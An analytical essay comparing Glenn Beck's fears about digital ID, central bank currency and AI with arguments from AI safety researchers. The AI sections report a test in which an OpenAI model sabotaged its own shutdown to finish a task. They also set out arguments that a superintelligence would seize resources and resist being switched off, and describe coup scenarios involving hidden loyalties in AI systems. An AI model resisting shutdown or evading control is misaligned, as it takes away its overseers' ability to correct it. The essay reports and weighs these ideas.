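Beck admitted that Apple's digital ID sounded appealing, but predicted that medical records would be added and that the ID would then determine who could enter a hospital, buy things or go online. He said this was "in the design, and they talk about it openly." Apple's product shows little sign of such a design and carries no medical records. He also said the ID was "tracking everything, everywhere you go, every dollar you spend." Apple said at launch that it can't see when or where people present the ID. Users have to take the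 company's word for that, and the statement doesn't cover what airport checkpoints record.

He then compared the technology with the mark of the beast in the Book of Revelation, without which nobody can buy or sell. "I'm not saying Apple is coming up with the mark of the beast," he said, but he thought the technology "sure kind of fits it." The comparison doesn't work for an optional ID. The mark is frightening because people can't refuse it, whereas a traveller can show a passport instead of using Apple's ID.

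Stanley raises the same worry more carefully. He notes that no law requires Americans to have a credit card, yet life is difficult without one, and a digital ID could become necessary in the same way. He also warns that Apple and Google, which run the dominant phone wallets, could become gatekeepers that charge fees, block uses they dislike or track people.

### From ID to digital money

Beck expects digital currency to follow soon after digital ID, and he expects governments to then approve or block individual purchases. On air he sometimes treats the two as the same thing. In *3 examples of EXACTLY why CBDCs are a THREAT to your freedom* he introduces a clip of an Australian politician as a warning about central bank digital currency, but the politician is attacking a digital identity bill and never mentions currency.

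His sequence could happen, but several things would have to go wrong. The ID would have to become necessary in everyday life, which a legal right to use paper documents could prevent. The central bank would then have to issue digital money to the public. *Here's why social media panic over digital currency is overblown* (Cercone, 2023) reports that the Federal Reserve was studying the idea in 2023. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies not to establish, issue or promote such a currency, and that July the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the Federal Reserve from issuing one. A later president could revoke the order, so a ban in statute would be much stronger protection.

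The currency would also have to identify whoever is paying. That is a design choice, since encryption can give digital payments some of the privacy of cash. Officials would need legal power to block lawful purchases, which Congress could deny them and people could challenge in court. Cash, cards and private payment apps would have to disappear or become hard to use, because otherwise anyone with a frozen digital wallet could pay another way.

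The usual objection to slippery-slope arguments, that nothing forces one step to follow another, is weaker for the early steps here than for the later ones. Once everyone carries a digital ID, adding a payment system costs little, and Stanley's point about businesses asking for whatever is easy to get applies to governments as well. The later steps depend on political decisions that people would notice and fight. In April 2023, banking experts told PolitiFact that, for technical, legal and political reasons, such a system was less likely to emerge in the United States than Florida Governor Ron DeSantis had claimed.

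In one of Beck's own clips, the president of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve Bank says he can see why China would want a central bank digital currency, because the government could use it to monitor every transaction and tax accounts directly. But he can't see why Americans would want one when they can already send each other money with Venmo, a payment app. The clip supports Beck's fear that such control is technically possible, but it also shows that at least one senior central bank official saw no good reason to build the system.

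However, a government doesn't need a new currency to control spending. In the 2022 broadcast Beck supported cutting Russia off from the world's financial system, but warned that the same methods "will be used against you." Those methods worked through ordinary banks, which already know who their customers are and can refuse a payment. Banning a central bank digital currency would not remove that power. Beck's older complaint about banks that deny credit to businesses out of favour describes the problem more accurately, because banks can already do this.

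## How does his view differ from that of AI safety researchers?

Beck usually focuses on who controls AI, while the best-known argument in AI safety is about whether anyone can control it. In his Stargate column, which The Glenn Beck Program reproduces, he wrote that the real winners would be "the companies that control the AI itself." But Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI risks, argues in *Control Inversion* that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it," so the companies would lose out along with everyone else.

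Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the starkest case that advanced AI would kill everyone in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this training produces drives that only loosely match what the trainers wanted, much as evolution gave people a taste for sweetness that a diet drink can satisfy. A system far cleverer than people would pursue its own drives, and would have reason to take resources and stop anyone from switching it off. They argue that nobody would survive the first serious failure to correct it, and that the danger would be the same whether OpenAI, the Pentagon or Beijing built the system.

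Other researchers dispute the step about drives, on which the argument mostly depends. Training makes today's models do roughly what people ask, and developers may be able to fix mismatches while the systems are still weak. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system that behaves well while people can correct it may stop doing so once they can't. Soares has also made the argument on conservative radio, in The Sean Hannity Show's *The AI Point of No Return* (2026).

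Beck's starting point is clear from a hypothetical he described in The Glenn Beck Program's *MAGA Goes Off on Pam Bondi's Hearing* (2026). He had asked his AI tool how America's founders would treat an invention that might put half the country out of work. He suggested that it could entrench powerful people at home or that a foreign country might get it first, but not that it might act on its own.

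### Where the two views overlap

But Beck also told Allie Beth Stuckey, another Blaze host, in May 2026 that "you're never going to be able to control" superintelligence, and he called every possible safeguard "a baby gate," according to Blaze Media. He compared superintelligence to an alien life form that might be hostile. He reaches the same conclusion as Yudkowsky and Soares, without giving their reasons.

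Beck had heard some of those reasons in February, when MIRI's Harlan Stewart appeared on The Glenn Beck Program. They discussed Moltbook, a message board where AI agents post to one another and where some had written about being conscious. Stewart said that humans had probably prompted some of the most prominent posts, and he worried that people would now dismiss better evidence that AI systems scheme. He pointed to a Palisade Research experiment in which an OpenAI model was told to allow itself to be shut down but sabotaged the attempt so that it could finish a task. Beck had described the experiment differently a few days earlier, saying that the model was told to prepare for a shutdown at midnight and "hid" instead.

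Stewart thought that today's agents probably aren't capable enough to be dangerous, but that developers' ability to steer them is falling further behind their capabilities. He wouldn't give a date for superhuman systems, which he said might be one or two years away, or ten. Beck is usually less cautious about dates.

Safety researchers, for their part, also study the question of who controls AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that anyone seizing a country has needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI could remove that check in three ways:

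- A head of state or a chief executive could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to him.
- A developer could hide secret loyalties in a system that the army or the government later adopts.
- A small group could keep the best systems for hacking, weapons design or strategy to itself.

This extends the point about clerks and informers from surveillance to force. The argument doesn't depend on an existing plot, and it applies to any president or company, including those Beck likes. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Beck interviewed in 2025, raises worries about both self-improving AI and concentrated power in The Sean Hannity Show's *Best of Hannity* (2026).

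*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose power even if every AI system does what its owner asks and no tyrant takes control. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to object.

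Beck came close to this in another February broadcast on The Glenn Beck Program, when he called today's threat "delegation without wisdom." He expects people to give AI agents access to their email and bank accounts because they are tired of making small decisions. He admitted that he had warned people against Face ID and then started using it because he was sick of passwords. He compared this to early industrialisation, which he said had "created disasters without a villain." Beck normally blames a villain, but this may be the best version of his argument, because it explains how people could lose their freedom without anyone at Davos having planned it.

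### The two statements he signed

The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, though the press release now carries a 2026 date. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Beck among the initial signatories, with the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. According to Blaze Media, Beck urged his listeners to sign, saying, "This is the end of humanity if we lose control of our technology."

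Beck was speaking with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who said that less than 5 per cent of Americans want a race to superintelligence. The institute's poll asked a slightly different question, and found that 5 per cent supported the current state of unregulated development. A better measure of support for the statement on superintelligence is the 64 per cent who said nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

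The Pro-Human AI Declaration, from March 2026, goes much further. Its endorsers, listed with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), include Beck, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and two co-authors of *Gradual Disempowerment*, David Krueger and Deger Turan. Five of the 33 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) bear directly on Beck's argument:

- **Liberty:** AI "must not curtail individual liberty, freedom of speech, religious practice, or association."
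- **Privacy:** People should be able to see, correct and delete their data, including whatever a system has inferred about them.
- **Personhood:** No AI system should have legal personhood, and nobody should design one that deserves it.
- **Oversight:** Highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control need independent review before development, by a body with authority to prohibit them.
- **Superintelligence:** The prohibition in the earlier statement applies here too.

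The privacy principle addresses well the "profiles and inferences" in the World Economic Forum report that alarmed Beck, but the Declaration never mentions surveillance or digital ID, his main concerns. The oversight principle is hard to reconcile with his 2023 view that regulation would only give the government more power. However, signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so Beck hasn't necessarily accepted every one.

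### His own remedies

In December 2025 Beck proposed a constitutional amendment called the "Prohibition on Artificial Personhood." He expects AI companies to campaign for AI civil rights, because nobody could shut down a system that had them, and it could vote. The amendment would deny every AI system legal personhood, constitutional protections and standing to sue or be sued. Corporations would keep their legal status, and Congress and the states could enforce the ban.

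The fourth clause, which Blaze Media prints in full, protects the use of AI in "commerce, science, education, defense, or other lawful purposes." The amendment therefore does not limit lawful government surveillance. A police department could still run AI over its camera footage, and an immigration agency could still use it to search medical records, unless some other law forbade it. The amendment also would not stop a superintelligence that ignored the law. It would help in the narrower case of a company claiming in court that its software has a right not to be switched off.

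Beck's amendment also leaves open a question he asked Stewart. If people create something conscious, Beck said, "then we would become slave owners. Would we not?" Stewart guessed that current systems aren't conscious but said it was very hard to know. The amendment would deny rights to an AI system "regardless of its capabilities or autonomy," so even a conscious one would have none. The Declaration handles this better because it also opposes building systems that would deserve personhood.

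Beck's other remedies mostly spread power out. His Stargate column calls for decentralisation. In his August 2026 broadcast on the singularity, he told towns to negotiate openly over data centres and ask for "the moon and the stars," such as the builder paying for 20 per cent of everybody's electricity, according to Blaze Media. A town might get cheaper electricity or keep the data centre out, but the company can build somewhere else, and a discount doesn't change what the AI does.

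Decentralisation, which spreads advanced AI among many owners, makes a coup harder but gives more people the chance to build something that nobody can control. This problem came up in February, when a colleague asked Beck which founder's view of AI he shared. He chose Benjamin Franklin, as imagined by Beck's AI tool, who would put fire to work but never leave it "ungoverned." Beck had summed up Franklin's position as keeping "the blueprints in daylight," completely open. That openness would help against a monopoly, but a ban on superintelligence would be very hard to enforce if anyone could copy the design.

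Deseret News (2025) reported that Beck had announced the tool, George AI, as part of an online library called The Torch. Gizmodo's *Glenn Beck Is Giving American History the Grokipedia Treatment* quotes his promise of "verified, factual, memorized, first source truth." In February he said the tool was about a year from completion and was costing him six figures a month.

He also said that George "knows nothing past 1820." But when he described its lesson on protest, he mentioned Martin Luther King and Gandhi, so either he was adding to its answer or the tool draws on later material. The New Republic quotes a joke from Right Wing Watch, a liberal monitoring group, that his AI George Washington sounds exactly like Beck. Beck was less sure about the imagined Franklin, saying he had "no idea" whether the real one would have said those things. Building such a tool is consistent with the statement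 he signed, whose organisers want controllable AI for specific problems.

### Who would enforce a ban?

The government is the obvious candidate to enforce a ban on superintelligence, but Beck distrusts giving it that power over the companies. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty under which even nine of the best AI chips from 2024 would need monitoring. An international authority that checks what people keep in their garages would resemble the one in Beck's novel *Agenda 21*.

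People close to Beck have objected to milder measures. Haskins opposed Sanders's proposed freeze on advanced AI. Chapados (2026), in *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?*, told Blaze readers that a Sanders bill might prove "a classic case of bloated leftism." Beck told Stuckey that a senior technology source expects governments to say "Stop, not allowed" as superintelligence gets closer. The source thought that if developers refused, countries such as Russia and China might start killing them. Beck was passing on a forecast, not recommending the killings, but it shows how badly enforcement could go without laws and courts.

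Tegmark gave a better answer on Beck's show, saying that exempting AI companies from safety standards that every other industry has to meet would be "corporate welfare." His example was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects and led to stricter drug regulation. The Blaze write-up says it caused over 100,000 birth defects, about ten times the usual estimate. Still, the case supports his argument more than he indicated, because an American regulator had refused to approve the drug and so spared the country most of the harm.

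A ban on superintelligence can also be defended on Beck's own principles. Sanders's wealth fund would give the government shares and votes in AI companies and let it direct them, whereas a ban would give it no AI to use. The government would therefore gain less power from a ban than from owning half of OpenAI, but only if the ban also applied to the government. Beck's amendment, which includes a protection for defence, shows how easily an exception could be added.

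Government control faced a real test on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had to disable them for everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes "a secret letter issued without warning" that effectively withdrew a technology worldwide. According to Tech Policy Press, the department eased the restrictions about two weeks later for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Lawfare reported in October that both models had returned on 1 July.

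The order showed that a government can stop a leading AI company within hours, though it didn't ban superintelligence. It also justified much of Beck's distrust. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts "murky." Congress had passed the export control laws, but Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of them unprecedented, because the order covered merely using a model. The order therefore at best partly meets Beck's usual test of whether Congress voted for something.

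The Spectator Australia's *Is the White House trying to hurt Anthropic?* (2026) called the intervention "haphazard, incoherent, and possibly corrupt." That criticism concerns how the government acted, while the libertarian objection is more basic and would apply even to a competent order. As Naomi Brockwell says, governments can jail people and companies can't, so a power to switch off AI is dangerous whoever holds it. A ban could best answer this objection if it were a public law with published reasons, a right of appeal and no exemption for the state. The Declaration moves toward this approach by opposing "unilateral corporate or government decree."

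### Can America win the race and also stop it?

Beck wants America, not China, to master AGI. This doesn't strictly contradict the statement he signed, which covers only superintelligence. But he has also said that AGI might become superintelligence in a single night, which would leave the country that wins the race to AGI only hours to stop.

In his August broadcast, Beck's first priority was to "make sure that China doesn't control" the outcome of AI, because China would use it for surveillance. But he also said that humanity has already passed the point of no return, which would make it too late for a ban. Tegmark had warned Beck's listeners against such fatalism, calling the idea that AI is unstoppable "the number one psy-op trick in the book." He pointed out that human cloning is feasible, but people rejected it. The comparison is limited, because human cloning never promised anything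 like the money or military advantage that AI does.

Tegmark calls the race with China to build superintelligence a "suicide race," which neither country can win because both would lose control. He thinks Chinese leaders value control even more than technological dominance, and so have a selfish reason not to build it. Beck's source seems to assume the same about leaders in Moscow and Beijing. The argument works only if leaders believe that nobody could control a superintelligence. A government that thought it could control one would still want to build it first, and its rivals would need some way to check what it was building.

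But America could keep China from dominating AI without building superintelligence itself, for instance by restricting chip sales and competing to build controllable AI tools. Beck seems aware that his own side may not take this approach. In February he guessed that Trump was closest to the imagined Alexander Hamilton, who would build the invention "boldly before the Spaniards do." Beck said he dislikes Hamilton because Hamilton would nationalise the invention.

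| | Beck | Researchers who fear loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Governments and companies use AI to watch and steer people; more recently, also AI that escapes control | A superintelligence pursues aims that nobody intended, and people can't stop it |
| Culprit | Global elites, technology companies, officials and China | Developers and countries racing to build what they can't steer, whatever their motives |
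| Evidence | Executives' remarks, official documents, past tyrannies and some safety tests | Experiments on current models, and arguments about how training works |
| Remedy | No AI personhood, decentralisation, local bargaining and keeping China from control; he also signed the call for a ban | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe, with independent or international enforcement |
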